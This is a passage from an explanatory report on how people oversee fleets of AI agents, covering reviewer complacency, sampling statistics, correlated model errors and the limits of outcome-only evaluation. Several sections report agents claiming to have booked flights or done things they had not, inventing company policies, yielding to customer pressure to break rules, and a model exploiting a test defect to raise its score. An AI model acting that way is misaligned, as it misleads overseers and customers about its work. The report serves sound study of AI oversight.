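People also check less when a system has worked well for them, which researchers call *complacency*. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that failed the supplied tests in another two. In the remaining two, its code had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read and run the code and question the agent, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

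Participants handed in the work without fixing the defect in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks that had a usable result. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly lower than when they had fixed the defect, so reviewers' confidence would have been a poor way to find the bad code. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

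It seems likely that people missed these defects because the passed tests persuaded them the work was finished. Rarity can't explain the misses, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. Some defects were also much harder to spot than others, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how often reviewers would miss defects in ordinary work.

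Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Visible failures may therefore make people more careful only briefly, but the numbers are small, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

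The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others skimmed summaries or approved commands without examining them. Several did this deliberately when little was at stake, which is often sensible. But some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. Habits like these could explain the growth in uncommented approvals at the software company that He studied.

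Each participant in that experiment supervised only one agent. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes one person working with a team of agents on three experiments. Of the agents' errors that were caught, the person caught 12% in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Errors that nobody noticed could not be counted.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean that the person reviewed badly, because the agents often found problems first, in code and logs. The person often caught errors that called for scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results. The person also lost track at times, and once told the team that it had not yet collected any data. The lead agent used the files on disk to correct this. The study can't show whether a person catches fewer errors as the team grows, because it has no comparison with smaller or larger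 teams.

### Keeping the skills that review requires

Even a reviewer who pays full attention may not recognise an error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is in the expected direction. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents a lot doesn't seem to teach people to check them.

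Using AI may even prevent people from learning to spot errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster at the task. People who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. Shen and Tamkin write, in a summary quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which a code reviewer needs.

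The experiment shows that people learned less about something new, but it would take a much longer study to show whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. The more immediate worry is that their successors may not learn those skills in the first place. A senior accountant knows from matching thousands of invoices by hand that suppliers often have an old order still on file, but a trainee who has only ever approved the agents' matches may not know this.

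### Can accountability and better displays help?

The usual reply is that people check badly because they face no consequences for doing so, and there is some evidence for this. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect on AI researchers.

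A reviewer with 14 seconds per item will still miss things, however accountable she feels. Finding out what she missed probably matters too. *The vigilance decrement* notes that in Mackworth's experiments, urging people to be attentive had no effect, while a break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

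Many reviewers get no such feedback in their ordinary work. The clerk who approves the $2,800 invoice won't hear about the $400 unless someone rechecks the payment and tells her.

Better displays can reduce the effort of checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that let a person step in while an agent works, and that perform better than agents left alone. This is good evidence for involving people, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they catch. Displays can also make supervision worse. Cummings and Mitchell tested one that predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and under heavy workload the drones queued for longer than with a similar display that gave no advice.

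A more modest approach is to make the error easier to see. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect stronger and longer-lasting signals more often. A screen that showed the order's expiry date in red beside the price would probably have saved the company $400. But if the screen also warned about every other detail that might matter, the clerk would soon have the same problem as the guard watching the trees.

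## How many runs must be examined to find the errors in a fleet?

Reviewers have time to check only a small share of a large fleet's runs, so an organisation has to judge the rest from a sample. The sample size needed depends on the purpose. A few thousand runs are usually enough to discover that a fault exists, even in a fleet that produces millions. Finding every run that the fault has spoiled requires examining nearly all of the fleet's runs.

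### The chance of seeing at least one error

Suppose a share *f* of all runs is wrong and a reviewer picks runs at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − f of being correct, so *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance *P* of seeing at least one error is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and the sample needed for a chosen P is

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan their audits of whether people understand AI-written research. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last two apply the same formula to rarer errors.

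| Share that is wrong | Checks for a 50% chance of seeing one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

When errors are rare, the number of runs a company must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. If one run in 1,000 is wrong, the company needs to check about 3,000 runs (2,995 by the exact formula). At six minutes per check, ten reviewers would need almost four working days. If errors were ten times rarer, the company would need to check about ten times as many runs.

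The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they look at. If they catch only a share *s* of them, *f* becomes *s* × *f*. In the baggage-scan experiments, people missed 30% of targets when targets were rare. Reviewers who missed the same share of errors would need about 4,300 checks instead of 3,000.

The formula also assumes an unlimited number of runs. The company that bought the air filters has only 3,000 invoices a month. If three of them are wrong, a random sample of about 1,900 is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. Correcting for the limited number of runs makes little difference when the sample is a small fraction of the total.

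*SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts from samples, explains that a sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the highest rate at which a sample of that size would still be reasonably likely to contain no errors. At the 95% confidence level it is about 3 ÷ n, where n is the sample size, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) turns this into a stopping rule, under which a reviewer who sees enough clean results in a row may claim that the error rate is below a chosen level, but never that it is zero.

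It is easy to read too much into a small sample with no errors. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a team of agents that keeps a statistical summary of research on human–AI collaboration up to date. Another agent, built on a different company's model, checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is encouraging, but it is still consistent with errors in up to about 9.5% of papers, or more if the checking agent misses some errors.

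### Does a larger fleet need a larger sample?

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. If every agent uses the same model, instructions and tools on similar tasks, 3,000 random runs are as informative about 10,000 agents as about 10. A large fleet helps because it produces the runs sooner. An agent that completes 20 runs a day would take five months to produce 3,000. A fleet of 1,000 such agents would produce 20,000 a day, so ten reviewers could finish the sample within a week.

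The same arithmetic makes testing before deployment look weaker. If the company tries its agents on 500 old invoices, an error that affects one run in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour too rare to observe during development can become prominent in use because people use the models so much. At 20,000 runs a day, the error that the test would probably miss would occur about 20 times a day.

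If the agents differ, each needs its own sample, because a sample of one agent's invoices is no guide to another agent's contract summaries. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears in 1% of runs, a reviewer must check 299 runs per agent. For 1,000 different agents, that is 299,000 runs, or about 374 working days for the ten reviewers. Even then, if 100 of the agents had the fault, it would not appear in the samples from about five of them.

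Relying on a fleet average instead of sampling each agent separately can hide a very bad agent. Suppose 999 agents are wrong on 0.1% of their runs and one is wrong on half. The bad agent raises the average error rate from 0.10% to 0.15%, which few people would notice. A pooled sample of 3,000 runs would include about three of its runs, and only four or five errors in total. If reviewers recorded which agent made each error, the same agent appearing at least twice would be a strong hint, but this would happen a little less than half the time.

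Most fleets probably fall between these extremes, with many agents built from a few templates. If 1,000 agents came from 12 templates, and agents from the same template behaved alike, 299 checks per template would be enough. That is 3,588 checks in total, or less than a week's work.

The difficulty is knowing which agents are alike. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs. The agents combined 14 language models with eight *frameworks*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Pairs of agents with the same model but different frameworks both succeeded or both failed on 71% to 93% of the bugs. Pairs with the same framework but different models did so on 47% to 88%.

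Good agents agree often even if their errors are unrelated, because agreement includes the tasks that both solved. The two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 each solved just under 80% of the tasks, so they would have agreed on about two-thirds if their errors were unrelated. They agreed on 93%, which implies that when one failed, the other also failed more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence for grouping coding agents by model before framework. But it comes from one set of public Python projects and a single run per task, and agents in a real company also differ in the files they can search. Two otherwise identical agents will behave differently if only one of them has expired orders in its database.

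### Knowing about a fault and catching every instance

A sample large enough to reveal a fault still misses nearly all the errors it causes. With 20,000 runs a day and an error rate of 0.1%, the fleet makes about 20 errors daily. Ten reviewers check 800 runs a day, or 4%, so on average their sample contains fewer than one of those errors. They need nearly four days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. By then the fleet has made about 75 errors, around 72 of them in runs that nobody has checked. If each of those 72 cost $400, as the air filters did, the company would have lost almost $29,000.

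The share of errors that reviewers catch is roughly the share of runs they examine multiplied by the share of errors they notice in those runs. If they examine 4% of runs and notice 70% of the errors in them, they catch about 2.8% of all errors. Drawing a different random sample of the same size doesn't improve this on average, and reviewers who miss 30% of the errors in what they read would catch only 70% even if they read every run.

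Finding one fault helps people find others like it, because they then know what to look for. An accountant who has seen one invoice matched to an expired order can ask for a list of all payments where the order ended before the invoice date, and a simple program can produce that list from the records of every run. Checking a sample reveals faults that nobody had thought to search for, and a database search can then find many of the other cases, provided the fault leaves a recognisable mark.

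The number of individual errors people catch depends on the percentage of runs they review, while their chance of detecting a fault depends mostly on how many runs they sample. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less, and that OpenAI escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review. At these rates, people personally catch almost none of the individual errors. However, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would detect a fault about as well among the 50 to 100 million a week that Anthropic's flagging rate implies as among a much smaller number.

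People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts each week, but these are flagged cases rather than a random sample, so they reveal almost nothing about what the monitors missed. Even if people read 50 random transcripts and found no errors, they could only rule out error rates above about 6%.

### Sound agents that look bad

Testing agents one by one also produces false alarms. Suppose a company tolerates an error rate of 1% and tests each of its 1,000 agents at the conventional 5% significance level. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% then has a 5% chance of failing the test through bad luck. If all 1,000 agents have that error rate, the company will flag about 50 of them. If ten agents instead have a higher rate and the test catches eight of those, staff will have about 58 agents to investigate, of which only about one in seven has an error rate above 1%.

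To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole fleet below 5%, the company can require stronger evidence before it flags an agent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of agents, so each agent is tested at the 0.005% level. With 299 runs checked per agent, this raises the number of errors needed to flag an agent from seven to 13, and the company misses more bad agents as a result. An agent with a 3% error rate, three times the tolerated rate, has about an 80% chance of being flagged when the threshold is seven errors, but only about a 12% chance when it is 13.

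It is often better to use the lenient test first, then check new runs from every agent that fails it. The second round would cover about 58 agents instead of 1,000. Two or three of the 50 unlucky agents would fail again, along with about six of the eight bad ones, so most of the agents still on the list would be bad. The runs must be new because repeating the test on the old ones would give the same results.

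### Errors that come in clumps

Reviewers may prefer to check an agent's runs in blocks, since they work faster once they understand what that agent does. Suppose they check 300 runs, 30 from each of ten agents. If an agent that has been wrong once is likely to be wrong again, later runs from that agent add less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when runs from the same agent are no more alike than runs from different agents, and 1 when each agent is either always right or always wrong. With *m* runs from each agent, the *design effect* is

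design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

and dividing the sample by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average error rate. With 30 runs per agent and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 300 runs carry the information of about 44. With a correlation of 1 they would be worth ten, because each agent would contribute a single fact.

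If one agent in 20 made a particular error on a fifth of its runs and the others never made it, the fleet's overall error rate would be 1%, and the correlation between errors in the same agent's runs would be about 0.2. Reviewers who checked one run from each of 300 agents would have about a 95% chance of seeing the error. If they checked 30 runs from each of ten agents instead, the chance would fall to about 40%, because most samples of ten agents would include no faulty one.

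A company can avoid the loss by picking individual runs at random from the whole fleet, however strongly the errors are correlated, as long as it draws conclusions only about the period it sampled. Predicting next month's errors is riskier, because hundreds of runs can go wrong together if a supplier replaces its price list or a database goes out of date. A clean sample from before the change doesn't rule this out.

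The usual industrial tables rely on a stronger assumption. The British Standards Institution's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assumes that defects occur randomly and independently. Where one defect in an item is likely to cause others, it recommends recording only whether the whole item is acceptable. For example, if an invoice is matched to the wrong order, its price comparison is meaningless and its approval is mistaken, but it should count as one bad invoice instead of three errors.

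### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company can limit shared faults by using models from several developers, or by giving the same invoice to two models and comparing the answers, but only if the models fail on different cases.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models made more similar errors if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google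 and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of this overlap arises because some questions have a wrong answer that almost everyone finds plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by comparing each pair of models' answers with those of the other models in the study, which covered 38 models and ten benchmarks. On its scale for agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was about 0.17 for pairs whose written responses shared the most patterns and about 0.09 for pairs that shared the fewest. Models therefore still agreed more than chance would produce, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. For a company, though,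 it makes little difference whether two agents approve the same wrong payment because their models are alike or because the invoice is confusing.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. In a smaller pool of 15 models, using models from different providers barely helped. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 between families on one set of questions, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

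Models also share errors outside mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. AI judges share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, so judges may miss the same errors as the agents they check.

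*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. By the design-effect formula, 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. For 30 repeated estimates from the same model, whose errors correlated at 0.91, the same formula gives 1.1.

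Most of these studies gave models questions with fixed answers and no tools. The 19 coding agents are closer to real work, and all 19 failed the same 55 of their 500 tasks. Twelve of those 55 needed only a small change in a single file, and human annotators had expected them to take under an hour. Agents in an accounts department might share fewer errors than the coding agents if they search different records, or more if they all read the same outdated price list. As Tieman and Markou argue, a comparison of agents should cover their instructions, memory and tools as well as their models, but their experiment tested only the models.

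Using more than one model can also make faults harder to find. If every agent uses the same model and a fault affects 1% of its runs, checking 299 random runs gives a 95% chance of finding it. If half the agents use a different model without the fault, the fleet's error rate falls to 0.5%, and it takes 598 checks to have the same chance. Mixing models is still usually better, because halving the damage matters more than finding the fault sooner, but the company should sample each model's runs separately.

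### Accepting or rejecting work in batches

Manufacturers have faced a similar problem for about a century. The US military had to test bullets during the Second World War, but testing a bullet destroys it. Harold Dodge, who popularised the method with Harry Romig, reasoned that inspectors should pick a random sample from each batch, or *lot*, and use the result to accept or reject the lot. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, stresses that the purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

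The simplest plan sets a sample size and a number of errors allowed. Treating each day's 20,000 outputs as a lot, a company could choose any of these three plans:

| Outputs checked | Errors allowed | Chance of accepting a day with 1% errors | Chance of rejecting a day with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 3% |

The ten reviewers have time for any of the three plans, which all give the same protection against a bad day. But the plan that allows no errors would reject about one good day in four. Allowing two errors requires 329 more checks and almost eliminates these rejections.

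How much the plan protects depends on what the company does after a rejection. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the common practice of inspecting every item in a rejected lot and replacing the bad ones. If the company did this under the third plan, the error rate of the work it released would average at most about 0.21% in the long run, however often the agents made errors. The average would peak when about 0.36% of the agents' outputs were wrong, because at higher rates the company would reject and correct more days' work.

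For this guarantee to hold, ten reviewers would have to spend about 24 working days inspecting the rest of each rejected day's work, and they would have to catch every error. The company would also have to hold back each day's work until the sample was finished, which is harder with agents than with bullets in a warehouse because agents often act immediately.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* applies the same approach to completed administrative records, which are closer to what agents produce. If a sample from one period contains too many errors, staff may inspect all the records from that period and redo the faulty work. The paper also notes that the threat of returned lots encourages suppliers to improve. That threat would not affect an agent, but it might encourage the team that maintains the agent to improve it.

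### Checking until the answer is clear

A fixed sample size wastes effort on agents that are obviously good or obviously bad. In *sequential* sampling, the reviewer examines one item at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. ISO (2006), the international standards body, says sequential plans need the smallest samples on average among sampling plans with similar statistical properties. It recommends them for high-quality products, where errors are so rare that ordinary plans need prohibitively large samples and some users give up sampling altogether.

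Reviewers who check results repeatedly so they can stop early need a test designed for this, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. If a company runs an ordinary 5% test on each day's new results from an agent that is working properly, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 working days. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured a similar problem in systems that use AI models to grade other AI models. A test repeated on a rolling window of recent results raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing had changed in any of them.

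The remedy it tested is an *e-process*, a running score that stays valid however often anyone checks it. Suppose the company tolerates a 1% error rate and wants to detect a rate of 3%. It starts an agent's score at 1, triples it after every wrong run, and multiplies it by 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98, after every correct one. If the true error rate is 1% or less, the score does not tend to rise, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. An agent that is wrong on 10% of its runs would reach 20 after about 40 runs on average.

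The score can also allow for the number of agents. With 1,000 agents, raising the bar from 20 to 20,000 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the fleet at or below 5%. The agent that is wrong on a tenth of its runs would then take about 115 runs to reach the bar, still far fewer than 299. But the workload is unpredictable, because nobody knows in advance how many runs a particular agent will need. An agent only slightly worse than the tolerated rate may go on for a very long time without reaching the bar.

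### Checking the riskier runs more often

Under random sampling, a $50 payment is as likely to be checked as a $50,000 payment. *Risk-weighted* sampling directs more checks to runs where an error is more likely or would do more harm. Bodkin and colleagues say that when failures are rare, auditors need such cues about risk to detect problems early.

Suppose 1,000 of the day's 20,000 runs involve a new supplier or an unusually large sum, and these contain half of the day's 20 errors. Reviewers check 500 of these runs and 300 of the other 19,000. On average, the runs they check contain about five errors a day, while a random sample of 800 would contain fewer than one. The company decides which runs count as risky, but the gain depends on errors being more common in those runs.

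The company can still estimate its overall error rate if it knows each run's chance of selection. Each error found in the riskier group counts as two, because reviewers checked half of that group, and each error found in the rest counts as about 63. The estimate will vary a lot from day to day, because a single error found among the ordinary runs adds about 63 to the total. If reviewers spent all 800 checks on the riskier group, the runs they checked would contain about eight errors a day, but they would learn nothing about the other 19,000 runs, including the one with the $400 overpayment, which looked routine.

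Researchers are working on ways to choose informative cases without losing the guarantees of a sequential test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests that limit false alarms whatever rule the auditor uses to pick cases and decide when to stop. *CELEUS* (2026) selects informative cases while keeping a valid range for the error rate throughout. But CELEUS assumes that the model stays fixed, so a company that updates its agents every few weeks would have to start again after each update.

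Bodkin and colleagues want at least some audits chosen at random, either across the whole organisation or within each part of it, so that the results can show trends. In the example, the 300 daily checks of ordinary runs serve this purpose. A day in which reviewers find no errors rules out an error rate above about 1% among ordinary runs, and ten such days rule out a rate above about 0.1%, if the agents have stayed the same and the reviewers have missed nothing.

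## What does tracking only outcomes leave hidden?

The sample sizes above apply only if a checker can tell whether a run was right. The easiest way to tell is to look only at the result. One database query can compare each of the air-filter company's 3,000 monthly invoices with its payment, while a person would need hundreds of hours to read the traces. Managers can also use the resulting success rate to compare agents that different departments have built with different tools, even if some of those agents keep no usable trace.

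Outcome checks also don't penalise an agent for taking an unexpected route. Suppose a process check requires the matching agent to search by order number, but the number on one invoice is illegible and the agent finds the right order through the delivery note. The process check would fail that run even though the agent found the right order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, warns against tests that require specific steps in a set order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

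An outcome check also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. An agent may tell a customer that her flight is booked, but Anthropic counts the booking only if the reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that language models used as judges systematically failed to detect runs in which agents announced success but the database showed otherwise.

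Neither company suggests ignoring the process, however. Google's example of an outcome-based check is an AI judge that assesses whether the agent's steps solved the problem successfully and safely. Anthropic doesn't trust test scores until someone has read some of the traces. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent benchmarks report only whether each run passed.

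### One success rate, many possible causes

Suppose each of the five invoice agents is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the payment. The workflow then succeeds on 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of invoices. It would succeed just as often if four of the agents never failed and the matching agent was right only 77% of the time. Either way, about 680 of the month's 3,000 payments go wrong, but the two situations call for different repairs:

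| | Five agents, each right 95% of the time | Matching agent right 77% of the time, the others always right |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate now | 77% | 77% |
| After perfecting the matching agent | 81% | 100% |
| After perfecting one of the others | 81% | 77% |

If the matching agent is the only weak one, perfecting it corrects all 680 payments, and improving any other agent corrects none. If all five agents are mediocre, perfecting one corrects only about 120, and the company might do better to improve something the agents share, such as the model or the quality of the scanned invoices.

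Counting more outcomes doesn't show which case it is. A full month of invoices measures the success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but that rate depends on five unknown error rates, and countless combinations of them would produce the same 77%. Someone has to look inside the runs to find out which combination is the real one.

### Failures that are not the agent's fault

A run may also fail for reasons outside the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, and used a language model to search 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks for specific kinds of problem. In roughly 40% of the failed runs, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but in a pass rate every failed run counts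 against the agent, whatever the cause.

Sometimes the test is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer under a written airline policy. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that better agents failed relatively often, and checked them by hand. They found that half of the benchmark's 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

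Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents had succeeded in all five attempts on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Anyone who saw only the original score would have blamed the agents for all of these failures, and might have paid for a better model when the policy needed rewriting.

In a similar example from Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research. The score was low partly because the grading software rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". It rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, so the grading errors account for an unknown part of the gain.

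Faults in test software can also inflate a model's score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a score that rose because one of the model's habits let it avoid a defect in the test software. When an engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

Even specialists in evaluation make such mistakes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed them within five weeks. The paper also describes how correcting another benchmark's grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A company that scores its own agents relies on similar software, usually without outside researchers to find the bugs.

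### Errors that surface elsewhere, or weeks later

Even if an organisation records where each run fails, and not only whether it fails, it can blame the wrong agent. Suppose the agent that reads the invoice gets the order number wrong and passes it on without any sign of trouble. The matching agent searches for that number, finds nothing and stops. A tally of where runs stop would count this failure against the matching agent, and engineers could spend weeks improving a search that already works. They need other methods to trace such a failure to its origin.

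A later agent can also hide an earlier one's mistakes. Suppose the reading agent gets the quantity wrong on 10% of invoices, but the price agent rereads each invoice and corrects four-fifths of these mistakes. Then 60 of the 3,000 monthly payments go wrong, and the workflow looks 98% reliable. If the company installs a cheaper price agent that compares prices perfectly but doesn't reread the invoice, wrong payments rise to 300 a month. The new agent would get the blame, although the reading agent has been making the mistakes all along.

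Agents often recover from errors within a single run, and tracking only outcomes hides this. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but a success rate doesn't show how much a workflow depends on these corrections.

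Some outcomes also take time to appear. The company might discover the $400 overpayment only when it reconciles its accounts with the supplier, perhaps six weeks later. By then another 4,500 invoices will have gone through the workflow. The team may also have changed the model or the instructions, in which case it can learn little from the failed run about the agents now in use.

Delays in finding errors make recent results look better than they are. If 2% of payments are wrong and the company discovers half of the errors within a month, the latest month's known error rate will be about 1% at most, while older months will be closer to 2%. Managers would see an apparent improvement every month, which would disappear as the company found more errors.

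In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that delayed feedback is one of the main difficulties in evaluating agents. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners working on 86 deployed systems, many of them in finance and corporate services as well as technology. Of those who gave their reasons for building agents, 80% wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues note that teams can measure time saved directly, whereas a reduction in risk takes much longer to show. An organisation that tracks what it can measure soonest will therefore tend to learn about speed before it learns about errors. For now, 74% of these teams have some protection because they rely mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work, but human evaluation becomes harder as the number of agents grows.

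### Runs that pass by a faulty process

The opposite mistake is to accept a run because its result was right. Suppose the reading agent misreads the air-filter invoice and records $12 a filter instead of $14. The matching agent happens to find the current order, the two prices agree, and the company pays $2,400, which is what it owes. Even an outcome check against the current contract would pass this run, but an agent that misreads prices will sooner or later cost the company money.

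Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters how an agent passes a test, because a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. If the agent's success depends on a quirk of the test, a small change may make it fail. They are responding to the objection that "a win is a win" and nobody should dictate how an agent gets there.

The objection is stronger for a large fleet than for a benchmark. If an agent succeeds on 98% of 3,000 real invoices, that figure already includes its lucky runs, and the agent should keep getting lucky about as often while the work stays the same. A faulty process matters most when conditions change or when it does harm that the outcome check doesn't measure.

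Harm outside the measured outcome seems to be common in simulated customer service. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, which grades runs mainly by the final state of the database. They call a run a *corrupt success* if it passes despite a serious breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check, inventing a company policy, or claiming to have done something that the agent hadn't. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Disqualifying the corrupt runs reduced the share of tasks that a model completed in all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%.

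These percentages depend heavily on how strict the rules are. A single breach disqualified a run, and breaches ranged from breaking the refund policy to ignoring a customer's question. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models tested, though the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. Cao and colleagues also found contradictions in the benchmark, so some agents may have broken rules that they couldn't consistently follow. But even the low end of the range would matter to an airline, because a customer who gets the right refund along with false information about her next flight still counts as a success in the database.

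The estimates are lower in software. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classified 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working fix through a poor process, for example by repeating failed attempts, undoing its own progress or never checking the result. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, and some models moved by up to five places when ranked by process instead of pass rate.

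Sahoo and colleagues scored each run partly by how closely it resembled other successful runs on the same task. They set the cut-off for a Lucky Pass at the score that had best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot study, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a passing run that looks like a failing one. This is a reasonable warning sign, but it could also penalise an agent that found an unusual and better solution, the error Anthropic's advice is meant to avoid. A patch from a lucky run may also be as good as any other. Cao and colleagues count broken rules, while Sahoo and colleagues measure disorderly work, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

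Failures can differ as much as successes do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Kirgis and colleagues compared the models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had roughly equal success rates on the corrected airline tasks. On the 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline comparing only their success rates would have missed this difference.

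### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

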